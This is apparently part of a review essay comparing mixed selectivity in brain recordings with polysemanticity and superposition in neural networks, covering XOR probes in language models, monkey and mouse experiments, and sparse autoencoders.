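Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the activity penalty, and Shi and colleagues report that they also observed incidental polysemanticity in trained models. The subtitle of the Lecomte paper uses the term "mixed selectivity" for the phenomenon, but a neuron's response in the small model is a weighted difference of two features. This mixing is linear, so it doesn't increase the number of tasks a readout can perform.

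The small model relies on features never occurring together. If the two features on a neuron did occur together, their effects would cancel, so training would favor separating them. Unrelated features rarely occur together in text, so this tendency may be weak, but its strength at realistic rates of co-occurrence is uncertain.

The model can't account for the neurons that respond to compound words. Each of its neurons can represent at most two features without interference, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases, all with positive activity, so opposite signs can't distinguish the phrases. Accidental sharing seems to better explain neurons with two or three unrelated meanings.

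### Reading XORs that no task seems to need

The mixed selectivity account predicts that a network will make combinations of features available to a linear readout. Language models do so even for combinations with no apparent use. Rohin Shah had claimed that if a model represents two features linearly, it will generally represent their XOR linearly too. Sam Marks doubted this, but his experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) supported it. Linear probes on models including LLaMA-2-13B could detect whether exactly one of two features was present, even when the features were as unrelated as the words "true" and "banana".

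A probe can detect "true and banana" or "true or banana" from activity that only adds the two features, but it can't detect their XOR, as the example of the mouse that must match a smell to a fruit illustrates. Marks's result therefore shows that the activity contains interactions between the features.

These interactions may be very small. Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons, and the XOR shifts each neuron's average response by 0.05 standard deviations of its noise, up in some neurons and down in others. A guess about the XOR based on one neuron would be correct about 51% of the time. If the noise is independent across neurons, a probe that combines all of them with the right weights would be correct about 94% of the time. So a successful probe doesn't show that the network devotes any neurons to the XOR.

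#### Side effect or preparation

Commenters on Marks's post proposed several explanations, most of which treat the XORs as either a side effect or something useful. In one side-effect explanation, a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on which other features are present. A neuron that helps compute two features may saturate when both are active, and attention heads, which move information between tokens, may contribute less to one feature when they are also carrying another. If these differences are systematic, a probe can use them to detect the XOR. This explanation predicts that the XORs will be faint and will also appear in a small network trained on a task for which they are not useful.

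The other explanation is that some XORs help to predict the next token. For example, combining a feature with one for the word "not" could capture negation. This can't easily explain the XOR of "true" and "banana", so Marks considered a broader version in which early layers compute many combinations, whether or not they will be needed, and later layers use the relevant ones. One commenter compared this to reservoir computing. It is also essentially the argument for mixed selectivity, applied to the layers of a language model.

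The commenter predicted that, if the broader version is right, the unused XORs should disappear when a model has little left to learn or when training favours sparse activity. Deleting them should also make the model worse at learning new tasks, including from examples in its prompt. The side-effect explanation gives no reason to expect deletion to impair learning.

Both explanations must account for why a model doesn't represent every possible XOR. A hundred features have 4,950 pairwise XORs, but more than 10³⁰ XORs if combinations of any size count. A model that computes pairwise XORs indiscriminately would need some way to avoid computing XORs of XORs. According to the side-effect explanation, interactions among three or more features are weaker and probes miss them. According to the usefulness explanation, XORs of three or more features are too rarely helpful to be worth computing, but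 Marks objects that his pairwise XORs didn't look useful either.

#### How strong the XORs are

The behaviour of ordinary probes suggests that XOR directions are weak. Let two features a and b each be +1 or −1, so that their product ab is their XOR up to a change of sign. Suppose the activity carries a with strength 1 along one direction and ab with strength s along another. A probe for a that trains only on texts where b is +1 uses both directions, with weights 1 and s, because ab equals a on those texts. Its output is a + s²ab, which becomes a(1 − s²) on texts where b is −1.

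If s is 1, the sum is always 0 on the new texts and the probe fails completely. If s is 0.2, the sum is 0.96a and the probe works almost as well as before. Probes often do transfer to texts that differ in features irrelevant to the task, which they couldn't do if XOR directions were as strong as those of ordinary features. But both explanations predict weak XORs, so successful transfer doesn't favor either one. Some XORs in Marks's discussion were strong enough to disrupt a method for finding a "truth" direction, and these are harder to dismiss as side effects.

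#### The comparison with random networks

A successful XOR probe is weak evidence that a network has learned to compute XOR. Hänni and colleagues show that random, untrained layers already make pairwise conjunctions readable when few features are active. Shi and colleagues give the error as roughly proportional to 1/√m for a layer of m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. If A and B are each 0 or 1, their XOR equals A + B − 2AB, so a readout that can recover A, B and their conjunction can also recover the XOR.

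Researchers should therefore attribute a model's XORs to training only if the trained model does better than a copy with random or shuffled weights. Even then, testing whether later layers use the interaction requires removing it while leaving both features intact.

Networks learn neurons for combinations when a task requires them. In the formulas that Kong and colleagues used, a successful neuron had positive weights for all four inputs of a clause and a negative bias, so it responded only to the complete clause. Shi and colleagues describe similar weight patterns that Adler and others found in networks trained on formulas made of pairwise conjunctions. These cases are clearer than the XORs because the networks must use the combinations to do the task.

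### Neurons that only look polysemantic

An analyst can also mistake an unfamiliar computation for a mixture of unrelated features. Consider a small ReLU network that multiplies two numbers. One way to do this is to use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

and approximate each square with a series of straight segments. For a whole number s that isn't negative, s² equals s + 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) and so on. One of the neurons would then compute ReLU(x + y − 2). It responds with 1 if x is 3 and y is 0, with 1 if y is 3 and x is 0, and with 4 if both are 3.

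Someone who varied one input at a time would find that the neuron responds to two independent variables, x and y, and might call it polysemantic. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity for them, with an interaction of 2, because multiplying x and y requires an interaction. But the network represents only two variables, so it has enough neurons and no superposition. The neuron has pure selectivity if x + y is treated as the variable.

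The relevant quantity may also be one the analyst doesn't know. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond to heating and to the mixing of two gases, which look unrelated to someone who hasn't studied thermodynamics. These cases probably explain some apparent polysemanticity, but they are unlikely to explain a neuron that responds to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text, unless those have something in common that nobody has noticed.

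A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might seem to represent two concepts, although it detects one string of letters. A method that counts the concepts a neuron responds to can therefore overestimate polysemanticity if it treats each meaning of a word as a separate feature. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound in measures of superposition and proposes a way to quantify it in individual neurons.

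Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and others in which the top texts for random directions formed a coherent pattern about as often as the top texts for trained neurons. This is probably because similar texts produce similar activity, so the few texts furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. A coherent set of top texts is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents one feature, or that the neuron is a more natural unit than an arbitrary direction. The experiment also undermines arguments for superposition that begin by giving each neuron a list of labels.

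### How much each cause contributes

In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers haven't measured how much each competing explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. They name three from earlier work: features at right angles to each other that don't line up with the neurons, redundancy caused by noise in training, and too few dimensions for the features. They add that toy models show only that having too few dimensions can cause polysemanticity.

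Newer experiments haven't filled the gap. Kong and colleagues varied the number of neurons in image networks without knowing the networks' features, and Chaudhari and colleagues, who did know the features, studied only toy models. The work on shared word forms addresses one source of misleading labels. A breakdown by cause would also need a rule for neurons with more than one cause. For example, a neuron could detect "social security" by combining two words, also respond to unrelated phrases because there are too many phrases to separate, and have acquired those particular phrases by chance.

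## Evidence from brain recordings

Neuroscientists can record some of the neurons in a brain area during a task and compare the recordings across areas, between trained and untrained animals, or between correct and incorrect trials. Most of this work tests for nonlinear mixed selectivity, and little of it looks for superposition.

### How common nonlinear mixing is

The case for mixed selectivity relies heavily on one set of monkey recordings, in which many of 237 prefrontal neurons showed nonlinear mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found it in a much smaller share of a larger sample. The study recorded 404 prefrontal neurons in two macaques, along with 654 neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to guide attention and movement. The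 monkeys saw a white square, remembered its location for three seconds and then saw a second square. They had to keep looking at the centre of the screen if the locations matched, and look at the second square if they did not. Dang and colleagues tested whether each neuron's preference among locations changed between the first square and the second, which would be an interaction between location and order.

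Dang and colleagues found a significant interaction in 35 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 parietal neurons (4.4%). But the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, so about 20 prefrontal and 33 parietal neurons would pass even if none had an interaction. So the parietal count is no evidence of nonlinear mixing, and the prefrontal count exceeds chance by only about 15 neurons. The prefrontal cortex still had more neurons with a significant interaction when they resampled the cells to make selectivity for single variables equally common in both areas. The test may have missed weak interactions, since the analysis included neurons with as few as six trials per location.

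The result also depends on which variables the analyst combines. When Dang and colleagues compared responses to the first square with activity during the delay, 11.5% of prefrontal neurons and 5.7% of parietal neurons showed an interaction. Interactions between location and reward were about as rare as expected by chance, although many neurons responded to reward. Dang and colleagues suggest that an animal wants the reward whatever the location, so downstream neurons have little use for the combination. This fits the idea that neurons mix the variables a task requires them to combine. However, the monkey had to compare the first location with the second to respond correctly, and none of these tests measured that interaction directly.

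#### Fewer cells, more information

In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) tested the interaction between two cues in a task that required it. They trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze whose starting walls were black or white. After a short delay, one arm appeared black and the other white, and the mouse received a reward for turning towards the colour it had seen at the start. The correct turn is therefore the XOR of the starting colour and the arrangement of the arms.

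Kira and colleagues measured activity with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent indicator inside a cell brightens when the cell fires. They classified a cell as mixed if it carried comparable amounts of information about both cues, and as pure if it carried information about only one. The mixed cells were strongly nonlinear, with average activity about six times as high for one of the four cue combinations as for the others.

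The table compares four brain areas: the primary visual cortex (V1), the retrosplenial cortex (which supports navigation), and areas MM and A of the parietal cortex.

| Area | Neurons imaged | More common type | Type with more information about the correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 2,084 | Pure | Mixed |
| MM | 2,439 | Pure | Mixed |
| Retrosplenial | 4,103 | No significant difference | Mixed |
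| A | 1,120 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Across the first three areas, 640 cells were mixed. They made up 41% of the cells classed as pure or mixed, but only about 8% of all the cells to which Kira and colleagues could fit their statistical model. The 8% is close to the prefrontal share in the macaques, although the two research groups used different criteria.

A few mixed cells can be more useful than many pure ones because a decoder that combines two readings is affected by errors in both. If a decoder identifies each cue correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it gets their XOR right only when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens 64% + 4% = 68% of the time. A mixed cell has already combined the cues, so noise in its response affects the result only once. Johnston and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that mixed codes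 are more reliable.

#### What happens on errors and before training

In the retrosplenial cortex, the average cell carried 86% less information about the correct turn when the mouse chose wrongly. In V1, MM and the retrosplenial cortex, information about the turn fell in populations of mixed cells but not significantly in populations of pure cells. A weaker memory of the starting colour was part of the cause. But even when memory signals were equally strong, the retrosplenial cortex carried less information about the turn before a mistake, so the failure to combine the cues was partly separate from forgetting.

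The macaque experiment found no such effect. In the prefrontal cortex, the average F ratio, a measure of interaction strength that is about 1 when there is no interaction, was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that interactions were so rare that they might not have detected a further decline, and that they had fewer error trials than correct ones. The result may also depend on which interaction is measured, because the mouse data show a decline in the combination that determines the correct response.

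Kira and colleagues also silenced patches of cortex with light. When they silenced a large part of the retrosplenial cortex, the mice chose correctly on only 56% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the mice need the area to do the task, but because silencing removes every signal there, it can't show that they need the mixed cells in particular.

To find out whether training produces the mixing, Kira and colleagues imaged other mice that ran through the same maze but never had to choose an arm. Mixed cells were much rarer in these mice, and their responses combined the cues more linearly, averaging 0.27 on an index from 0 (linear) to 1 (most nonlinear), compared with 0.54 in trained mice. A visual after-effect of the starting colour should have appeared in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Random wiring alone can't easily explain it either. However,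 the untrained mice had no reason to remember the starting colour, and their neurons carried less information about it when the arms appeared, which may account for some of the missing mixing.

Learning can also change mixing within a single session. In the macaque task, the second square on non-matching trials always appeared at one reference location, which changed between sessions. As the monkeys learned the location, the average F ratio in the prefrontal cortex rose from 0.99 to 1.15. Dang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Hebbian plasticity, a learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, produces nonlinear mixing in recurrent networks. The initial wiring may therefore provide some mixing, which experience then adjusts.

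#### What brain scans can add

Recording from single cells in people requires surgery, so Taylor and Xu used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, to look for interactions. Thirteen people viewed pictures from eight categories, such as faces, cats and chairs. In one task, they looked for a picture from the wrong category, and in the other for an exact repeat. Taylor and Xu analyzed only blocks containing neither, so the two tasks differed in what people were looking for but not in the kind of pictures they saw.

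Using pattern difference decoding, Taylor and Xu found interactions between category and task in the parietal cortex and in a lower region that responds to the shape of objects. The evidence was strongest in part of the parietal cortex involved in visual short-term memory, where the effect was significant in eight of the thirteen people. They found no significant interaction in the early visual areas V1 to V4 taken together. But direct comparisons between early visual, object-related and parietal areas found no significant difference, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing is rarer in early vision. In every region, the interactions were much weaker than the effects of category and task alone.

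Each functional MRI measurement covers a block of tissue containing many neurons. If the signal added up their activity, it couldn't show an interaction unless some neurons had one. But it could hide interactions, because a neuron with an interaction of +1 would cancel one with −1. Taylor and Xu mention this as a possible reason for the weak result. The blood signal may also not be proportional to neural activity, which could make linear mixing look nonlinear. They consider this unlikely because several regions carried information about both category and task without a significant interaction. Functional MRI can therefore suggest nonlinear mixing in a region but can't measure how many neurons are responsible.

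### Whether mixing is random or organised

If neurons mixed variables entirely at random, they would not fall into groups with similar responses. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that neurons in the parietal cortex lack such groups. In an experiment by Raposo and others, rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and chose one of two ports to report their judgement. Few parietal neurons responded only to the choice or only to the type of stimulus, and most responded to some mixture. A linear classifier could still easily decode the task variables from the population. Vaccari and colleagues also found no clear categories among neurons in a part of the macaque parietal cortex involved in reaching.

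Mixing was more structured in a recording from the anterior intraparietal area of a person with paralysis, who imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Different groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, cells mixed the side of the body with whether the movement was imagined or attempted, in no particular pattern. The researchers called this partially mixed selectivity.

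This pattern would save neurons if the brain seldom needs to combine hand signals with shoulder signals, which is Tye and colleagues' argument for limiting mixing. It doesn't clearly support superposition, which predicts that features that often occur together tend to have separate neurons. The hand and shoulder fit this prediction, because people use them together whenever they reach for something. But the left and right sides of the body shared neurons, even though people often use both hands together.

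Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, distinguish mixed neurons that form categories from those that don't. This distinction is separate from whether the neurons mix nonlinearly. If every neuron responds as w₁S + w₂C, with its own random weights, the population has no categories, but its responses to the four conditions still lie in a plane. If the population instead consists of four types of neuron, each responding to one combination of S and C, it is completely categorical, yet its responses span all three possible dimensions. Categories do limit dimensionality when there are many variables, because t types of neuron can't span more than t dimensions.

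Raposo and others' result therefore shows that rat parietal neurons are diverse, but does not show that they support XOR. By contrast, the mixed cells in the mouse data tended to respond to a single combination of cues, an orderly pattern that does support XOR.

#### Neurons that only look pure

Vaccari and colleagues warn that a neuron that seems to respond to one variable may also respond to others that the experimenter never tested. Suppose each neuron has a 20% chance of responding to any given variable, independently of the others. If an experiment tests two variables, 89% of the neurons that respond to at least one will respond to only one. If it tests ten, 30% of them will. The same population can therefore look mostly specialised or mostly mixed, depending on how many variables the experiment tests.

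Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, report both apparently pure and mixed cells. They trained two macaques to judge whether two successive displays had the same number of dots, and recorded 691 prefrontal neurons. Of the 117 neurons selective for the decision ("same" or "different"), 68 (58%) were selective for nothing else.

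More neurons were selective for number and for the decision than would be expected if the two kinds of selectivity were independent. Of all neurons, 147 (21%) were selective for the first number, the second or both. With independence, about 21% of the decision neurons would also be selective for number, but about 42% were. Some of this overlap may arise because neurons with strong or reliable responses are more likely to pass any test. A neuron that responds only when both displays have three dots would also be selective for the first number, the second number and the decision.

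Whether a neuron's selectivity counts as pure also depends on the choice of variables. A neuron that responds only to "same" has pure selectivity for the decision but nonlinear mixed selectivity for the two numbers.

### High dimensionality and abstraction

If a population represents every condition separately, a readout can group the conditions in any way, but training it on one condition won't help with another. Neuroscientists therefore also test whether a population represents a variable in an abstract form, meaning that a decoder trained on some conditions can read the variable in conditions left out of training.

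The number task shows a shift from detailed to abstract coding within a single trial. Viswanathan and colleagues used displays of one, three or nine dots, giving nine possible sequences, three with equal numbers and six with different numbers. A decoder identified the exact sequence best while the second display was visible. After the display disappeared, it identified the decision best, with almost perfect accuracy, and the population carried little information about the numbers. The monkeys didn't yet know which movement would be correct, because a coloured cue showed them only at the end of the trial whether to hold or release a bar for each decision. The decision signal was therefore separate from both the numbers and the movement.

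Viswanathan and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish "same" from "different" using trials with only two of the three numbers. When tested on trials involving the third, its accuracy was well above chance. If each neuron had responded to just one of the nine sequences, the decoder would have learned nothing about the sequences left out of training. A code for nine separate sequences spans eight dimensions, while a signal for the decision alone needs only one.

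Even in this experiment, the population didn't represent every variable abstractly. A decoder trained to read the number of dots in the first display failed on the second, and vice versa. So the population represented "three dots, shown first" differently from "three dots, shown second", which is useful while the monkey is still comparing the two numbers.

#### Why linear mixing helps generalisation

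When neurons mix two variables linearly, the effect of one variable is the same whatever the value of the other. Let u be the change in activity when S changes from 0 to 1, and let v be the change for C. If r₀ is the activity when both are 0, then the activity in any condition is

r = r₀ + Su + Cv

so switching S always moves the activity by u. A readout whose weights respond to u but not to v will therefore detect S equally well in both contexts. Such a readout exists unless u and v point along the same line. Training in only one context may not find it, however, as Taylor and Xu's example of a shifted boundary shows.

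Nonlinear mixing adds a term SCw, so the change caused by S is u when C is 0 and u + w when C is 1. A readout of S trained in one context should still work in the other if w is small compared with u, but it can fail if w is large enough to reverse the change.

A modest interaction between S and C can allow both generalisation and XOR. Suppose three neurons respond as S, C and ½SC, and a readout learns S by using the difference between the responses to S = 1 and S = 0 as its weights. If it learns when C is 0, it gets weights of 1, 0 and 0 and a threshold of 0.5, which also works when C is 1. If it learns when C is 1, it gets weights of 1, 0 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.625. This also works when C is 0, because its sum is then 0 when S is 0 and 1 when S is 1. A readout with weights of 1, 1 and −4 solves XOR, because its sum is 0 when S and C are equal and 1 when they differ.

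The drawback is a smaller margin for XOR. The two groups of conditions lie 1 unit apart along the first neuron's axis when grouped by S, but at most 0.24 units apart when grouped for XOR, so much less noise would disrupt the XOR readout.

#### Codes that do some of both

Recordings often show this kind of compromise. In the macaques that remembered the locations of squares, Dang and colleagues plotted the population's responses to the eight locations around the reference, separately for the first and second squares. Each set of responses lay roughly in a plane. The two planes were separate but almost parallel, at an average angle of 17 degrees in the prefrontal cortex and 11 degrees in the parietal cortex. The geometry of locations was therefore largely the same for both squares, although some prefrontal neurons changed their preferences.

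In the human scans, a decoder trained to distinguish categories in one task still performed above chance in the other, even in regions with interactions. In the object-related areas, the distances between categories stayed similar in both tasks, as if the task had shifted or rotated the whole arrangement. In the parietal cortex, the distances changed, and they changed more in people with stronger interactions.

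Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, found both independent and interacting signals in the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements. Two macaques performed two attention tasks and a memory task in the same session, while electrodes recorded from 576 sites over 12 sessions. One direction in activity space separated the attention tasks from the memory task, and another separated the two attention tasks from each other. Another component represented the interaction between task and the location the monkey had to attend to or remember.

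Each electrode picked up spikes from several neurons, so a site that responded to both task and location might have been near two purely selective cells. Adding their spikes together would not create an interaction, so the interaction component is better evidence of nonlinear mixing than the site's response to both variables. The monkeys always performed the memory task last, because they preferred it and refused to return to the others afterwards. Some of the difference between it and the attention tasks could reflect the passage of time.

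These results weaken the claim that the cortex generally maximises dimensionality, but they fit a more limited version of the mixed selectivity account, in which the neural code is additive except for the interactions that tasks require. They are also compatible with superposition, because a layer that only stores features is additive too.

### How much correlated behaviour explains

Most of these tasks present their variables in balanced combinations, so that one doesn't predict another. Outside such tasks, behavioural variables are correlated, and a neuron that responds to one can appear to respond to several. Suppose a neuron fires only while a mouse is resting, at a rate of 1. If the mouse rests 30% of the time and freezes 10% of the time, always while resting, the neuron's average rate is 1 during freezing and 0.22 at other times, so it would look selective for freezing too.

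Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, estimated the size of this effect in CA1, part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. They used calcium imaging to record from 16 freely exploring mice over 64 sessions and compared each neuron's activity with 17 behavioural variables, including position, speed, head direction and contact with objects. They made these comparisons using mutual information, which detects any statistical relationship, including nonlinear ones.

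About 26% of the neurons were selective for at least one variable, and 19% of these appeared selective for two or more. After the researchers controlled for correlations between the variables, the number of neurons with multiple selectivities fell 41.4%, from 1,480 to 868, or from about 4.9% to 2.9% of all recorded neurons.

The 41.4% figure depends on decisions the researchers made in advance. Some rules counted related variables as one, for example by treating freezing as part of rest, or by giving walking and resting priority over speed. Another rule merged selectivity for a place with selectivity for the zone containing it. These rules accounted for most of the drop, so the 41.4% largely measures how often the original list described the same behaviour twice. Where no rule applied and the variables were correlated, the researchers tested statistically whether a neuron carried information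 about each variable beyond what it carried about the other. It did in 92.7% of 260 such pairs.

The correction can also leave false mixing in place. Pospelov and colleagues simulated neurons that were matched to the real neurons but responded to only one variable. After the correction, 4.5% of the simulated neurons still appeared to respond to two or more variables, compared with 11.2% of the real selective neurons. The method can also miss relationships that unfold over several seconds, such as the link between the direction a mouse faces and the place it reaches a moment later, and it can't correct for behaviour that nobody measured.

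This study counted neurons that respond to several variables and didn't test for interactions, so its result applies to both linear and nonlinear mixing and can't be used to reduce the macaque or mouse-maze figures by 41%. But behaviour can also create false interactions. In the maze, the correct turn is the XOR of the two cues, so a cell that responded only to the turning movement would show a strong interaction between them. Kira and colleagues guarded against this by including the mouse's running in their model and analysing the first second after the arms appeared. About 85% of the cells that carried information about the turn also carried information about at least one cue, so few can have signalled the turn alone. Movements that the treadmill didn't register could still have contributed to the interactions.

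### Looking for superposition in brains

None of these recordings shows that a brain area stores more features than it has neurons. The experiment with dot displays had only 48 distinct conditions and 691 neurons, so it could not have revealed more independent features than neurons.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues developed an automatic measure of how easily a person can interpret what a neuron, or a direction in activity space, responds to. They applied it to image-processing networks and biological neural data, and found directions that were easier to interpret than single neurons. They conclude that superposition "may underlie robust and efficient representations in the brain as well".

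Superposition would make some directions in neural activity easier to interpret than single neurons, but so would features that are at right angles to each other and don't line up with the neurons. The result supports studying directions as well as neurons in the brain, but showing superposition requires comparing the number of features with the number of neurons.

#### Counting features from a sample of cells

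This comparison is harder in a brain than in an artificial network because experimenters record only some of the cells. Suppose an area has 1,000 neurons and represents 1,000 features along directions at right angles, each spread over many neurons. It has one dimension per feature, so there is no superposition. If experimenters record only 100 of the neurons, the 1,000 directions are projected into 100 dimensions, with typical overlaps of about 0.1. If only a few features are active at a time, a nonlinear decoder might recover far more than 100 of them from this sample. The sample would then have a packing degree above 1, although the whole area has a packing degree of 1.

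Superposition requires more features than there are neurons in the whole population, not just in the recording. To test for it, researchers would have to decide where that population ends, since features may be spread over several layers or neighbouring areas, and then estimate its size. A small sample can also make them undercount the features, because those that the whole population represents clearly may be too faint in a few of its cells for a decoder to find.

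The features must also vary independently, unlike the hand signs and coin sides in the earlier example. Showing that d features vary independently takes more than d conditions. Rare features require many more presentations. If a feature appears in one image out of 10,000, collecting 20 examples of it takes about 200,000 images. At one image per second, that is about 56 hours, during which the recording must stay stable and the neurons must keep responding to the features in the same way.

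Finally, a decoder can recover features that the brain never uses. To support superposition as an explanation of why neurons mix features, researchers would also need to show that changing activity along a feature's direction produces the corresponding change in downstream activity or behaviour.

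## When treating the two as one phenomenon misleads

Researchers in both fields often use the vocabulary of mixed selectivity and superposition interchangeably. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe an image-model neuron that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles, and write that in neuroscience polysemanticity "is usually called 'mixed selectivity'". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, write "mixed selectivity / polysemanticity" as a single term. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write that superposition typically leads to "mixed selectivity, or polysemanticity".

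Each of these statements is defensible, because polysemanticity and mixed selectivity in the broad sense both describe how a neuron responds. But a reader who also takes "polysemantic" to mean "in superposition" will wrongly treat evidence for mixed selectivity as evidence for superposition. Black and colleagues avoid this by calling superposition "related to, but not the same as" polysemanticity.

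The word "superposition" has two meanings as well. Klindt and colleagues start from Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which a network uses superposition if its activity for "A and B" is the sum of its activity for A and its activity for B. They then add the condition that some feature directions overlap. Under both definitions, activity is a linear function of the features. A neuron whose response to A and B is additive can't have nonlinear mixed selectivity for A and B, so superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity exclude each other unless the analyst counts the conjunction of A and B as a separate feature.

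### The case for a common treatment

He and colleagues present mixed selectivity and superposition as a case study that both fields could share. Neuroscientists could use sparse autoencoders, which express activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, to look for individual features in recordings. Interpretability researchers could ask, as neuroscientists do, how mixing makes a system more flexible.

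He and colleagues organise their paper by neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. They discuss mixing at the level of physical parts, where researchers measure what single components respond to. Neuroscience and interpretability research observe the same kind of thing at that level. The two explanations differ at the level of the problem, which He and colleagues consider relatively underexplored in interpretability research.

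Klindt and colleagues propose one theory for both brains and artificial networks. They assume that the world contains features, such as the presence of an elephant, that some process turns these features into an image, and that a network turns the image into activity. Neither step is linear. Adding two photographs pixel by pixel, for example, gives a blurred double exposure, not a picture of both objects. But the two steps together can be close to linear. They gave an image model generated pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball and of both. The activity for the first two pictures, added together, resembled the activity for the third. In ten further examples, this resemblance was significantly stronger than the resemblance between the activities for the two single-object pictures. The same comparison on raw pixels showed no significant effect.

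Klindt and colleagues' framework has three steps. Identifiability theory, which studies when data determine the hidden variables behind them, gives conditions under which a network trained to classify objects represents the features through a linear map. Sparse coding then looks for a dictionary of directions, a few of which add up to each pattern of activity. Finally, researchers test whether the recovered directions make sense to people, for example by asking them to pick the odd word out of a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which precision on a test of this kind was 46% for a standard decomposition of word statistics and 92% for a sparse one. The journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), presents the framework as linking neural coding in biology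 to the transparency of AI systems.

The steps still make conflicting assumptions. The theorem behind the first step assumes that there are as many dimensions as features and that all the features vary at once. The sparse-coding step is meant for layers with more features than dimensions, and its guarantees require sparse features. Klindt and colleagues list both mismatches as open problems.

Superposition accounts also leave open the binding problem. If activity simply added up the features in a scene, a blue triangle beside a red square would produce the same activity as a blue square beside a red triangle, and no readout could tell the scenes apart. To avoid this, a network has to combine colour and shape while the objects are still separate, which takes nonlinear mixing. The superposition framework therefore works best when activity is additive and explains least about the nonlinear mixing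 that is central to the mixed selectivity account.

### Whether removing the mixing costs ability

The work on prefrontal cortex that links mixed selectivity to flexible behaviour concerns neurons that combine variables nonlinearly, in tasks that require the combinations. A neuron can respond to two things, such as lipstick and wild boars, without meeting either condition. A researcher who applies the prefrontal work to such a neuron may conclude, without good reason, that the mixture supports flexible behaviour and that removing it would make the network lose some ability.

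Suppose a neuron responds with 1 to lipstick and 1 to boars, and no picture contains both. If two neurons replace it, one for each feature and each with the old neuron's output weights, every sum in the next layer stays the same and the network loses nothing. The same replacement fails for a neuron that adds two features A and B, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. This neuron responds with 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If two neurons replace it, one for each feature and each subtracting 0.5 before its ReLU, their summed response is 0 to neither feature, 0.5 to either one alone and 1 to both. These responses are additive, so the next layer loses the conjunction.

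Methods that split polysemantic neurons can't preserve a network's behaviour if later layers need a neuron's response to several concepts together. *DUNE* (2026) describes one that replaces a polysemantic unit with a subunit for each concept, aiming to leave the network's behaviour unchanged. For every input to the unit, it multiplies the highest concept score by a margin between 0 and 1. If the result still exceeds the other scores, only the subunit for that concept receives the input. If no concept or group of concepts meets this condition, all the subunits share the weight equally. With two concepts and a margin of 0.5, an input with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 goes to one subunit, because 0.45 is greater than 0.2, while an input with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 is shared. Ivanov and colleagues describe a related method, PURE, which splits a channel of an image model according to the different input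 patterns that drive it.

The most successful split in the experiments by Kong and colleagues removed the mixing between clauses but kept the mixing within each clause, which the task requires. Researchers who report the effect of removing mixing should therefore specify which mixing they removed. Some mixing may have no function, as when features share a neuron because of random starting weights.

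Mixing may help only with future tasks, so a fair test would also train new readouts on new tasks before and after the split and compare how well they learn.

### What a sparse autoencoder returns

The opposite mistake is to treat a population with mixed selectivity as a compressed list of features. Liu and colleagues assume that neural systems use superposition, citing growing evidence of mixed selectivity in artificial and biological systems, including the monkey prefrontal recordings. But those recordings covered too few conditions to reveal more independent features than neurons. They also mainly showed nonlinear mixing, whereas Liu and colleagues define superposition as a linear map from features to activity.

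Polysemantic neurons aren't a sign of compression in artificial networks either. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports that they appear even when there are fewer features than neurons. The paper attributes this to networks computing with overlapping codes, each of which represents one feature across several neurons.

Someone who thinks of neural activity as a compressed list of features will expect a sparse autoencoder to recover those features. The autoencoder computes z = ReLU(Uh + b) from the activity h and reconstructs the activity as Dz + c. The entries of z, called latents, usually far outnumber the neurons. In the standard design, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. That penalty favours the true features only under certain conditions, one of which is that the features are sparse.

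A population might add two binary variables, h = Su + Cv, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. If an autoencoder has one latent for S and another for C, their total activity in the four conditions is 0, 1, 1 and 2, which averages 1 when the conditions are equally common. A third latent for "both", pointing along the diagonal between u and v, could represent the last condition with an activity of √2 instead of 2, which lowers the average by 15%, to 0.85. The other two latents would then be inactive when both variables are present, so no latent would represent S in every context. If S and C were each present on only 1% of inputs, independently, the third latent would lower the average by 0.3%.

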